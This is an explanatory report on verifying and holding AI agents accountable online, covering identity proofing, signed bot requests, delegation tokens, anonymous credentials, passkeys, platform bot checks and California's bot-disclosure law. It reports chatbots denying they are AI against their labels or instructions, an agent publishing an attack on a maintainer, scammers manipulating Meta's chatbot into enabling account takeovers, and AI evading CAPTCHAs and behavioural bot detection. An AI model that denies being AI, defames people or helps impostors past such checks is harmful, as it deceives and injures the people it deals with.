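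The standard allows remote checks a fair number of errors. Software that inspects photographs of documents may accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. Liveness detection must let through fewer than 7% of impostor attempts. If the two checks failed independently, up to 7 in 1,000 forged applications would pass both. A fraudster with one good forging tool might get more through, and an AI agent could submit thousands of applications. Providers must also run separate fraud checks, which should catch some of these. The document error limits do not apply where the provider can check a digital signature inside the document, as with a passport chip.

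The 2025 revision by Temoshok and colleagues added controls against deepfakes. In an injection attack, a fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds forged video into the connection between the applicant's device and the provider's system. Providers must look for signs of this, such as a virtual camera or software imitating a phone. They must also analyse every image and video for manipulation, test their detection software against known forgeries and record how many it misses. In a live video session, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, cryptographic confirmation from the camera or device.

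Temoshok and colleagues concede that all remote proofing is vulnerable in some way, and that live capture and liveness checks cannot stop every attack. They tell providers which controls to use but give no measured success rate against current forgeries. Tools for forging video have also had more than a year to improve since publication. An on-site session using equipment the provider controls removes the easiest route for an injection attack.

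Proofing establishes who opened an account. Dana could still let an agent use it, as she could with a personhood credential, but that matters less here because the service knows whose account it is and can hold her to its rules if the agent insults another member. Theft is a harder problem. DiResta describes scammers who asked Meta's AI chatbot to add email addresses to other users' accounts, then reset the passwords and took over the accounts. The verified name on a stolen account belongs to the victim, so the service could punish the wrong person.

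### Pseudonyms with a verified person behind them

A service can hold Dana accountable without showing everyone her name. She could post under a pseudonym while a separate body keeps enough information to exclude her. CanDID, the system that Juels and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes this approach. Maram, Malvai and colleagues, in *CanDID*, designed it to draw on accounts that people already have, so that no bank or government office has to start issuing new credentials. A committee of computers, which different organisations can run, does the checking:

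1. **Import.** Dana logs in to her account on the US Social Security Administration's website, which displays her Social Security number. CanDID's software proves to the committee that the page came from that site and contains the number, without showing them the number.
2. **Duplicate check.** The committee computes F(k, v), where v is Dana's number, k is a secret key and F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Each computer holds only a share of k and a share of v, so none of them learns the number. If the result is already in the committee's table, it refuses her. Otherwise it adds the result and issues her one master credential.
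3. **Separate pseudonyms.** For each service, Dana gets a further credential with a new pseudonym and only the facts that the service needs, such as that she is over 18. The committee first confirms that these facts and the master credential belong to the same name, again without seeing it.
4. **Revocation.** When a government adds someone to a sanctions list, the committee searches its concealed records for that name, allowing for differences in spelling. It then publishes the matching credential on a list of revoked ones.

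The design tolerates fewer than a third of committee members being dishonest, so a committee of ten could include three dishonest members. However, the guarantee that services cannot link Dana's pseudonyms by pooling their records assumes that no committee member is malicious.

Juels told Communications of the ACM that such a system creates "a higher level of accountability", even if an AI is typing. The revocation procedure is for finding a credential from a known name, whereas Shambaugh knew the account and needed the name. To help him, somebody would have to keep a record connecting pseudonyms to people and decide when to open it. Maram and colleagues note that cancelling stolen credentials already requires a stored link between a user's unique number and pseudonym. Storing such links would make a breach of the committee more harmful.

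In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare argues that a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Combining anonymity with accountability probably requires governance, rules and enforcement, according to Cloudflare, and no widely deployed system combines the two. CanDID's committee would provide such governance, but Dana would have to trust whoever chose its members.

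### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea required something similar by law, without the cryptography. From 2007, large websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post on message boards, though users could still display a nickname. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reported that several celebrity suicides, allegedly caused by malicious comments, had created support for the law in both main parties. According to Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, an earlier rule had covered political websites from 2003. The 2007 rule applied to sites with more than 300,000 visitors, and the government later lowered the threshold to 100,000.

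The effect on abuse seems to have been small. Poynter cites a study by the Korean communications regulator that found malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010), which compared message boards before and after the rule, found fewer posts, comments and participants, and more deleted posts, but no drop in slander or swearing in posts.

Other evidence is more favourable. The law's start date created a natural experiment, because the law rather than users determined who had to verify. Cho and Kim used it in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* to study how anonymity affects what people write. Related research on the law found a significant fall in uninhibited language, largest among the heaviest users. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) judged the policy a partial success that had kept public support.

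These findings may be compatible. The heaviest users could have moderated their language while the boards as a whole changed little, and a drop in posting would reduce the number of insults even if the share of posts containing them stayed the same. The rule also predates AI agents, so the findings are evidence about whether identification restrains people, not whether it makes them supervise software. The level of abuse also doesn't show how often verification helped victims find the person responsible.

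Sites that held verified identities became attractive targets. Poynter describes hackers flooding Korean sites, presumably to steal those identities. In July 2011, intruders took personal details of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The rule may not be why that data was stored, since Korean sites also collected such data for commercial reasons, but it gave large sites another reason to keep it.

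The news site Media Today became subject to the rule on 1 April 2010 and challenged it 19 days later, according to Open Net Korea's English text of the judgment (2023). On 23 August 2012, all eight judges of the Constitutional Court found the rule unconstitutional. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports that they concluded it infringed users' free speech and control over their personal information, and site operators' free speech. Lee adds that the judges thought fear of punishment discouraged people from voicing dissent.

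The judges also held that a restriction on speech needs a clear public benefit, which they did not find. *South Korean Constitutional Court declares Internet "Real Name Policy as Unconstitutional"*, a news report posted to an ICANN mailing list, quotes two of their reasons. Illegal posts had not declined sharply, and users had fled to foreign sites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage. An agent's operator could switch to a foreign site more easily than a person who wants to talk to friends on a Korean one.

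The court has since distinguished between types of site. In January 2021 it struck down a separate real-name rule for news sites during elections (Election Judgments, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*). In 2022 it upheld, by five votes to four, identity checks on message boards run by public institutions. Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* reports that the court viewed these boards differently from ordinary forums.

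### A signed request, step by step

An agent has no identity documents, and its operator may be a company. Many agents already identify themselves to websites, but the usual methods are weak. A program can name itself in a line of text called a User-Agent header, but any other program can send the same line. Operators can publish the internet addresses they use, but many of those addresses belong to cloud companies that rent them out.

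Web Bot Auth is an attempt to replace these methods with digital signatures. A working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, is building it on an existing standard called HTTP Message Signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the 1 September draft. Suppose a company called Fernhelp runs gardening assistants that visit Dana's forum.

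1. **Fernhelp publishes a key.** It creates a private key and a matching public key, and puts the public one in a directory at a standard location on its website.
2. **The assistant signs its request.** It uses the private key to sign the name of the forum's site, the address of Fernhelp's directory, a creation time and an expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The signature travels with the request, along with the directory's address and a fingerprint that shows which key to use.
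3. **The forum gets the key.** On Fernhelp's first visit, the forum fetches the public key from the directory over an encrypted connection. It keeps a copy for later visits.
4. **The forum checks the signature.** If the signature fits the key and has not expired, the forum can attribute the request to Fernhelp's directory address. It can then admit, limit or block requests from that address.

If the directory is temporarily unreachable, the forum should record the request as unverified rather than invalid, because a failed download doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

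A valid signature proves that someone holding one of Fernhelp's published keys signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that a signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Fernhelp's web address might belong to a registered company or to an anonymous person who bought the name yesterday. The operator could also abandon that address and start using another.

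When an agent posts to a forum, the minimum signature on its request covers the site but not the text of the post. Anyone who intercepted the signature could use it to send different text to the same forum until it expired. The agent can prevent this by adding and signing a digest, a short fingerprint of the text. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and contain no text to protect. A forum that wants to hold Fernhelp to its exact words would have to require a signed digest.

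Stolen keys are another weakness, because the draft contains no way to revoke a key. Fernhelp can remove a stolen key from the directory, but each website will keep accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, a copy lasts a day.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter excludes authenticating the end user for whom an agent acts, so the forum can learn that a request came from Fernhelp, but not that Fernhelp was acting for Dana. Meunier and Major point out that a key tied to an individual would let sites track that person, and that a key for a company or role avoids this. The charter also excludes techniques for telling people from bots that do not take part.

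Some large companies already use the method. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots and employs Meunier, reports that it signs requests from its own platform, as do OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The standard is late. The IETF working group's charter set April 2026 as the date for submitting the specification for approval, but the September draft was still with the group. According to the group's slides, no clear view of the scope emerged from its first meeting.

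### Permission to act for a named member

To connect the assistant with Dana, the forum needs a second signed statement, often called a delegation token. It might contain the following:

| Part of the token | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal | Dana, a member whose identity the forum has checked |
| Agent | Fernhelp's assistant, with its public key |
| Scope | Replies on the plant pests board, up to ten a day |
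| Expiry | 31 January 2027 |
| Serial number | A number that Dana can use to cancel the token |

Dana logs in to the forum and approves these terms, and the forum signs the token and gives it to Fernhelp. When the assistant writes a reply about greenfly, it sends the token with the text and signs both with Fernhelp's key. The forum checks that the token is genuine and current, that Dana has not cancelled it, and that the reply is within its scope. It also checks that the key in the token matches the key that signed the request, so someone who copied the token could not use it without Fernhelp's private key. The forum then publishes the reply as "Fernhelp for Dana" and keeps the signed request.

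Suppose the assistant next falsely accuses a local nursery of selling diseased plants. When the owner complains, the forum can show that Fernhelp's key signed those exact words and that Dana had allowed the assistant to post on that board. Dana cancels the token, and the forum refuses the assistant's next post because it checks its own list of tokens before accepting each one. If a different company had issued the token, the forum would have to ask that company whether the token was still valid, which would reveal when and where Dana's assistant was active. Short expiry dates avoid the need to ask, but a cancelled token keeps working until it expires.

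The token shows what Dana permitted, but she may never have seen the accusation. The operator of MJ Rathbun also denied reading the attack on Shambaugh beforehand. A token would not have settled whether that was true, but with one GitHub would have known whom to ask. Whether Dana, Fernhelp or both should compensate the nursery depends on the forum's rules and the courts.

A forum can build such a system for its own members, but common standards for agents are at an early stage. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a future document. Proof of Talk describes a draft from March 2026 that would extend OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. The draft requires an identifier for the agent and one for its owner, and defines trust levels from L0 to L4. No IETF working group had adopted it, and it was due to expire on 27 September. The OpenID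 Foundation has a community group on AI identity, but it has no specification yet, and developing protocols is outside its remit.

In April 2026, participants at the W3C, which develops web standards, proposed a community group for an agent registry, on the premise that there was no agreed way to verify an agent's identity, controller and authority before dealing with it. The W3C's format for signed credentials became a full standard in May 2025. It specifies how to express a claim, but not who may issue one or why anyone should believe it.

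A token that names Dana is only as reliable as the check that established who she is. Government schemes might provide that check in some countries. Proof of Talk notes that EU members must offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, while the UK abandoned its digital ID scheme in July.

Longer chains of delegation are harder to follow. Dana's assistant might pass the work to another agent, or hire a person through RentAHuman, a service that agents use to give people tasks. DiResta writes that no protocol yet exists for managing or even declaring such relationships. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent fetches a page through another company's remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. To keep Dana answerable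 at the end of a chain, each participant would need a token from the one before, granting no more than Dana first permitted.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site meant for AI agents, has the opposite impersonation problem from Dana's forum. 404 Media reported that people have posed as agents there. A humanity check could not expose these impostors, because a real agent's owner could pass it just as easily. Signed requests wouldn't keep people out either, because a person can write a post and have an agent submit it with a valid signature.

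Naming the owner of an account or agent works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the post, because the owner answers for it. That would be enough for a victim of libel or fraud, but it would not help a researcher studying how AI agents behave among themselves, who needs to know which posts the agents wrote.

### Agents that do not sign

Signatures and tokens identify an agent only if its operator is willing to use them. The operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, would have had little reason to volunteer a name. Meunier and Major accept this limit, writing that their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

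Meunier and Major reject the inference that once honest agents sign, websites can treat unsigned traffic with more suspicion. They write that a site that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", although it remains free to set its own policy.

The strength of the reply depends on who else uses the site. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, of which 900 come from people, 80 from honest agents and 20 from agents posing as people. Before any agent signs, 2% of the unsigned posts come from impostors. If all the honest agents start signing, 920 unsigned posts remain and the impostors' share rises to 2.2%. The forum learns little from a missing signature, because people do not sign their posts either. If the forum received only the 100 posts from agents, the same change would raise the impostors' share of unsigned posts from 20% to 100%.

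A site with human users therefore needs another way to separate people from software, such as examining their devices and behaviour, before it can infer much from a missing signature. Cloudflare doubts that distinguishing people from software will remain useful, because a person buying concert tickets and an AI assistant buying them for that person have the same goal and, in its view, both need anonymity.

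The site could instead require a verified principal for every account, including those people use themselves. If an unsigned agent posted from Dana's account, she would still be responsible, and an operator who wanted to stay hidden would need a stolen or borrowed identity. This would cover the agents that signatures miss, but would also bring back the universal identity check that South Korea's court struck down for large websites.

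## The case for checking devices and conduct instead

A site can learn little from a missing signature, so it has to judge its visitors some other way. In April 2026 Cloudflare argued that sorting people from software is the wrong aim, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A shop may welcome a search engine's crawler but want to keep out a person testing stolen card numbers. Cloudflare would have the shop consider how a visitor behaves and whether the shop can support that behaviour. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells bot management software that makes such judgements for websites.

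### Judging visitors by what they do

Methods for detecting humans online rely on the patterns people leave when they use a keyboard, screen and browser. Cloudflare gives examples of users who may not fit those patterns: a company director who has a browser summarise the news, a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader, and an office that sends all its employees' traffic through one shared gateway. A filter based on typical human behaviour could block any of them.

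Site owners often have more specific worries, such as whether a burst of requests is an attack, whether a crawler sends enough readers to justify its load, or whether somebody is clicking on adverts to cheat the advertiser. They can investigate all of these without deciding who is human.

A site has to work from indirect evidence, such as a visitor's internet address, the details of the encrypted connection and the name the visitor's software reports. Suppose that a site allows ten requests a second from each address. If one address belongs to a privacy service that many people share, the site might guess that it has ten users and allow a hundred requests a second. The guess may be wrong, and the same details can also be used to identify someone's browser and track it across the web. Cloudflare concedes that a defence against abuse can become a way to track people.

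In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe Precursor, one of the company's newer products, which analyses features such as the rhythm of cursor movements throughout a visit. A one-off test at the start would miss a shopper who browses in person and then hands the checkout to an AI assistant. In one 24-hour period, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 sites and other web domains. Lee and Elmore report that suspicious behaviour often begins partway through a visit, and that control often passes from person to agent and back.

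Those figures show how widely Cloudflare's customers use the product, but not how often it classifies visitors correctly. Mauro Migliardi's warning that AI can imitate keyboard and mouse input applies here too, although imitating a person over many pages should take more resources than doing so once. Mistakes could also become harder to notice, because Cloudflare plans to let sites show suspected bots invented prices or stock levels, and a person mistaken for a bot might believe them.

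Checking conduct is a reasonable way to protect a server from overload. It is a weaker defence against impersonation, because an agent that posts at a normal pace and follows the rules gives a forum no reason to act, even if every member thinks it is a person. MJ Rathbun's activity around the clock would have stood out on GitHub, but Shambaugh already knew that the account was software, and he could not have learned from the pattern who ran it.

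### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare calls the choice of two properties from decentralisation, anonymity and accountability a trilemma. Each pair describes a different kind of system:

- **Decentralised and anonymous.** This is ordinary browsing. Anyone can visit without permission or a name, and a visitor whom the site blocks can return with a new account.
- **Decentralised and accountable.** Many sites let people log in with an account from another company. The site can hold the account to its rules, but the visitor has to register, and the other company learns which sites they use.
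- **Anonymous and accountable.** Cloudflare's nearest precedent for this pair is the certificates that websites use to prove they control their addresses. Authorities issue these under common rules, public logs expose bad ones, and an authority that breaks the rules faces consequences. No equivalent exists for visitors.

Personhood credentials belong to the third pair, with issuers providing the governance, but they achieve each property only in part. They look like a counterexample because the gardening forum could ban Dana for good without learning her name. However, her pseudonym stays the same at every visit, so the forum can connect everything she does there. It can exclude her but cannot make her pay damages. Several issuers can compete, but somebody must decide which ones to accept, and each extra issuer could give her a spare account.

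The trilemma is better understood as a description of existing systems than as a proven limit. Cloudflare supports it with examples but does not prove it, and the company's stated goal is a web that is "privacy-preserving, open, accountable". If a system can have some of each property, designers can argue about how much of one to give up for another. Cloudflare insists on decentralisation for the open web, which conflicts with any scheme that depends on a few approved issuers.

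It expects that sites without a better option will settle for the second pair and require an account even to read. Reddit, a network of discussion forums, is moving that way. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years*, reported that in October 2026 Reddit announced plans to make logging in standard, after two decades of letting people read without an account. In the second quarter, 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily users were not logged in. Velasco (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users To Log In As Google AI Cannibalizes Search*, attributes the change to falling traffic from Google. This supports Cloudflare's concern about AI services that use a site's content without sending readers back, but it is poor evidence that impersonation is leading sites to require accounts.

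### Privacy Pass, step by step

Cloudflare's alternative to an account is a token showing that a visitor has passed some earlier check. It has accepted such tokens since 2019 through a system called Privacy Pass, which the IETF later standardised. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, define four roles. The client is the visitor's software, such as Dana's browser, and the origin is the site she wants to use. An attester checks something about the client, and an issuer creates tokens for clients that pass. The exchange has six steps:

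1. **Challenge.** Dana's browser asks the forum for a page. The forum replies with a request for a token and names an issuer it trusts.
2. **Stored tokens.** If the browser already has a suitable token, it goes straight to step 6.
3. **Attestation.** Otherwise, an attester that the issuer trusts checks the browser. It might set a CAPTCHA, look for evidence of a genuine device or confirm that Dana has a valid account somewhere.
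4. **Request.** The browser picks a random number, combines it with a fingerprint of the forum's challenge and disguises the result. It sends only the disguised version to the issuer.
5. **Issuance.** The issuer signs what it receives. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original.
6. **Redemption.** The browser sends the token to the forum, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has already spent the token there.

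The disguise, called blinding, prevents the issuer from recognising the token later. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues) specifies two versions, one of which uses RSA signatures. An RSA issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, private. It signs a message m by dividing mᵈ by N and taking the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and again taking the remainder after division by N, which gives back m.

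An example with small numbers shows how blinding works. Let N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the browser wants a signature on 5. It picks a random number, 2, and calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer sees only the 7. It calculates 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and sends back the 28. The browser divides 28 by its random number to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

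The issuer's records contain 7 and 28, while the forum's contain 5 and 14. Pooling the records does not link the two pairs. Another browser that wanted a signature on 2 and picked 26 as its random number would also have sent 7, because 2 × 26³ leaves the same remainder. Every possible token fits every request equally well. Real RSA keys in this system are 2,048 bits long, but the reasoning is the same.

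No amount of computing power can undo this disguise, and Davidson and colleagues require the same of any other method of issuing tokens. This gives Privacy Pass an advantage over the personhood protocol in which an attacker who broke the cryptography could link Dana's old accounts. Someone who broke RSA could forge new Privacy Pass tokens but could not mathematically trace the ones Dana had already spent.

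Other information can still identify her. If the forum and the issuer both record her internet address, they can match the visits without breaking the cryptography. A dishonest site could also try to get her browser to use a public key that nobody else has, which would make her tokens recognisable. Davidson and colleagues recommend using an anonymising service to hide addresses in some arrangements, and they warn against checks that identify individuals when one company acts as attester, issuer and origin.

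### What a token cannot do

Cloudflare says its systems handle billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' addresses. The method works at scale, but Celi and colleagues write that tokens "prove nothing other than that they have been created by a given server". A token doesn't show the forum how many tokens the same person holds or whether Dana gave hers to an agent.

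The tokens are also hard to control once issued. In Cloudflare's example, a client receives 100 tokens and starts to consume too many resources after one or two sessions. Nobody can cancel the remaining tokens because nobody can identify them. The client can also get more, because the issuer never hears about the abuse.

That lack of feedback also makes it hard for a new issuer to build a reputation, because sites cannot report that a particular issuer's tokens tend to come from troublesome visitors. Another, more practical drawback is that every use requires a separate token.

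An attester's failure can affect honest users. Davidson and colleagues consider a security flaw that lets clients cheat one of an issuer's attesters. A site that sees only the issuer's signature cannot tell which attester vouched for the client, so it may have to distrust all of the issuer's tokens until the attester fixes the flaw.

### Rate limits and credits

Cloudflare is helping to develop two replacements, partly because of AI agents. Its *Anonymous credentials* (2025) begins with a person asking a phone to order a pizza. A program on the phone or a remote server then visits the restaurant's website. If thousands of customers' agents run on the same servers, blocking those servers because of one bad agent would block everyone's orders. The restaurant needs a way to limit each agent without learning whose it is.

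Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC) replace single-use tokens with one reusable credential. The method resembles the counter that would let Dana's forum allow three accounts per person. The client has a secret s, and the site sets a context c, such as "pizza orders, 5 December", and a limit of, say, 20 uses. For each use, the client picks a counter i from 1 to 20 and calculates a tag from s, c and i. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is genuine and that i is within the limit.

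Different values of i produce tags that look unrelated, so the site cannot connect one order with the next. A client that tries a twenty-first order has to reuse a value of i, which produces a tag the site has already seen. The client gets a fresh allowance the next day, or at another site, without going back to the issuer, and it needs no separate token for each use. The scheme also limits the damage from a bad client, but the site still cannot withdraw the rest of that day's allowance.

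*Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an IETF draft from April 2026, applies ARC to agents. The draft argues that when an attester has many subscribers but only a few use a particular site, limiting the attester's total traffic would do little to control any one of those few, whereas ARC can limit each agent separately. It also notes that the site can't keep lists of banned or approved agents or audit a bot's behaviour, since these depend on recognising the same agent again.

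Anonymous Credit Tokens, or ACT, give the site more control because the client must get a new credential from it after each spend. Suppose that Dana's credential holds 100 credits and a forum post uses one. Her phone reveals the credential's serial number, which makes that credential unusable afterward, and proves that it holds at least one credit without revealing the balance. If the forum accepts the request, it signs a new credential for the remaining 99 credits. The forum hasn't seen the new credential's serial number, so it cannot connect Dana's next post with this one.

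With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a forum that detects abuse can refuse to issue a new token for the unspent credits, so the abuser loses all of them. Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* describes revocation as setting a token's value to zero. ACT can also let a client prove that it has a good history with a service without revealing which client it is. An initial issuer could ask for this proof of good history with the site before granting more credits, which would provide the feedback that Privacy Pass lacks.

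But if Dana's agent libels a nursery and the owner complains two days later, the forum has already handed over the change and can no longer tell which credential the agent used to post. The forum could hold back everyone's change for longer, but honest members would then have to wait between posts. ACT therefore suits abuse that software can detect at once, such as a flood of requests, much better than a false statement that a person has to recognise.

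Neither method by itself stops an operator from collecting a thousand credentials. The number an operator can collect depends on what the attester requires. If it requires only a solved CAPTCHA, it will not stop anyone who can pay CAPTCHA workers. To make credentials scarce, the attester needs evidence of something that costs more to duplicate, such as a physical device.

### What a passkey or a face scan shows

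A passkey replaces a password and is usually stored on someone's phone or computer. When Dana creates one for the forum, her phone generates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it gives to the forum. At each login, the forum sends a random number. The phone checks her face, fingerprint or PIN, then signs the number. Apple's Face ID and Touch ID check the face or fingerprint on the device, and the forum receives only the result.

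Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, favours device checks. He told a podcast that passkeys require somebody to touch, do or look at something, which "actually just proves there's a person there", 9to5Mac reported. In Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, he calls Face ID, Touch ID and passkeys "the most lightweight way" to check for a person.

A passkey signature doesn't prove that anyone touched a device. A passkey can also be stored in ordinary software, such as a password manager, and somebody could write a program that reports a touch that never happened and still sends the forum a valid signature of its number.

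Hardware attestation makes it harder for a program to pass as a genuine device. The manufacturer installs a key in a protected chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement that a passkey belongs to a genuine device of a certain model. A program running on a rented server cannot produce that statement without access to such a device. A website that receives the statement has good evidence that somebody controls the device and some evidence that a human unlocked it.

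A website that accepts a passkey has no evidence that the person using it is unique. Face ID compares a face with the one stored on the same phone, and does not check whether that face also unlocks 40 other phones. One phone can also hold passkeys for many accounts, each with a different key so that sites cannot link the accounts. An operator with a hundred accounts might need only one phone and a hundred face scans.

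A passkey doesn't show who wrote a post either. Dana can unlock the phone once and let an agent write for the rest of the day. If she had to unlock it again before each post, that would show that somebody approved the post, or at least touched the sensor, but the agent could still have written it.

### Reddit's labels and selective checks

Reddit combines evidence about conduct and devices. On 25 March 2026 Huffman announced a policy titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes the policy's four parts: labels for permitted bots, removal of harmful ones, checks on suspicious accounts and easier reporting for users.

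Reddit began labeling automated accounts on 31 March. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that programs built with Reddit's own tools carry the label "Developer Platform App", and other automated accounts that Reddit has registered or identified carry "App". According to PPC Land, a volunteer moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for repetitive tasks could also be labeled. Reddit encourages such people to keep a separate account for automation.

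Most Reddit users never face a check. If an account shows signs of automation, Reddit may ask it to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit began with Face ID and passkeys and was considering World ID, which could also show that the person is unique. Huffman's least preferred option was to have another company check a government document, and Reddit would use that option only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia.

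Huffman was more cautious about passkeys in his announcement than on the podcast. He acknowledged that they show only that a human probably did something, and do not distinguish one individual from another. That fits Reddit's limited aim. Huffman wants "a real, live human behind the accounts", whatever tools that human uses. The company does not ban AI-written posts, and lets each community set its own rules. A member who reads a moving story on Reddit therefore cannot infer from a passed check that a person wrote it.

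Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. PPC Land corrected its article to say that these removals are a long-standing operation, so they are not a result of the new checks. The figure also does not show how many of the accounts were posing as people, how many were removed by mistake or how many bots remained.

Even a low error rate would affect many people. Rijo's figures imply that about 52.6 million people a day used Reddit while logged in during the second quarter of 2026. If Reddit's software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, about 52,600 people would face a check. Most could presumably pass it in seconds, so the people harmed most would be those who lacked a suitable device or failed the check for some other reason.

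Users raised that concern as soon as Huffman announced the policy. One said Instagram had closed her account after mistaking her for a bot, that videos of herself had not persuaded the company, and that she could not appeal to a human. Others feared that people would report accounts with unpopular opinions as bots to trigger a check, since Reddit planned to use reports and even critical comments as evidence. Huffman's post described no specific safeguards against this. Several users said they would leave if Reddit ever required identity documents.

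### X's liveness checks

The social network X introduced a similar scheme in October 2026. According to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), "unusual or automated-looking activity" triggers the check. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that the user can then record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID. X also plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera.

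A selfie video shows a face, which X could in principle compare with the faces behind other accounts, but only by keeping sensitive data. The video could also be forged in the ways that NIST's identity rules are meant to detect. A waving hand reveals much less about the user, but one person could wave for any number of accounts, and forging a hand may be no harder than forging a face. Because the user chooses among these options, an attacker can pick the weakest.

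Hutchinson writes that various reports suggest X's bot problem has grown worse since Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, and promised to defeat the bots. X has also launched its own bot accounts that use its AI model, Grok. The launch coverage gives no error rates for the new check. To judge X's scheme or Reddit's, an outsider would need to know how many real people the software flags, how many of them fail the check, and how many known bots pass.

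Both schemes depend on the first stage flagging unusual behavior. An agent that is active at human hours and varies its style may never be asked to show a face or touch a sensor. Checking everyone would prevent this, but much of the method's appeal is that it leaves most users alone.

### Dependence on device makers

The strongest device checks rely on manufacturers, so if sites accept only attested hardware, Apple, Google and a few others help decide who can use those sites. Cloudflare warns that such a rule would exclude people with older devices, and that requiring an Apple or Google account would exclude people on less common platforms. It also acknowledges that when tools let people prove something, sites may start to require that proof.

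Davidson and colleagues raise the same objection to Privacy Pass, because a site could admit visitors with a token and refuse everyone else. They want issuers for the open web to accept several kinds of evidence, so that someone whose device cannot produce an attestation could solve a CAPTCHA instead. A token would then show only that the visitor passed one of the checks, and an attacker will choose the easiest. Since CAPTCHAs no longer stop capable AI, accepting them would admit many of the agents the site wanted to exclude.

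Adding more issuers can make users easier to identify. If Dana can choose among 200 issuers and picks one that few people use, her choice helps to identify her. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of issuers and attesters to protect privacy concentrates power in those that remain.

Cloudflare nevertheless argues for building anonymous credentials, because sites already require accounts and block shared addresses. A browser can show Dana an explicit request for proof and let her refuse, whereas she may never notice that a site is collecting details of her device. The company's test for whether to continue is that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still access the web. Cloudflare writes that "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

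The test gives designers a clear principle, but Cloudflare does not specify what share of sites would have to require attestation before the test counts as failed, or who decides. It also admits that nobody yet fully knows how to build the open system of issuers that the test requires. X's selfie option would probably pass, since a home-made computer can have a camera. Reddit's passkeys probably would too, as long as Reddit accepts passkeys stored in ordinary software. If agents learn to fake both, the obvious next step for either company is to require a manufacturer's chip, which Cloudflare would not want them to do.

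## The case for laws that make bots identify themselves

A disclosure law requires an automated system, or whoever is responsible for it, to state that it is automated, while people carry on posting as they do now. If sites instead accepted only devices with a manufacturer's chip, every user would have to pass a check so that the sites could catch automated accounts. Under a disclosure law, Dana could join her gardening forum under her pseudonym without a passport, an iris scan or a newer phone.

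The basic notice takes little work to provide. A developer can write it once, and it will reach everyone who uses the product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025), an analysis of a proposed disclosure law, describes an opening message or a banner as relatively simple to program.

A bot labelled as AI may still deny it during a conversation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), an analysis of the same bill, quotes tests that WIRED reported in 2024. Meta had released chatbots modelled on celebrities, with a line under each profile picture stating that AI generated the messages. When WIRED asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, it answered "No AI here" and kept denying it when pressed. WIRED also tested a telephone bot from the company Bland AI and easily got it to claim to be human, despite its instructions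 to disclose that it was AI. Those models are old now, but the tests show why a disclosure law may need one rule for the opening notice and another for the bot's later answers.

A general duty to disclose would also make concealment itself an offence, whatever the bot's purpose. Suppose Dana discovers that a forum member she has confided in for months is software. If she lost no money and the software told her nothing false about anyone else, she would have little to take to court without such a duty. California's main bot law does not require disclosure for every purpose.

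### SB 1001 and the two deceptions

California passed SB 1001 in 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), the text of a bill to amend it, shows how narrow the offence is. Someone breaks the law only if all of these hold:

1. A person uses a bot, which means an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Companies count as persons when they use one.
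2. The bot communicates online with someone in California. Any public website or app counts, however small.
3. The user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. The user's purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
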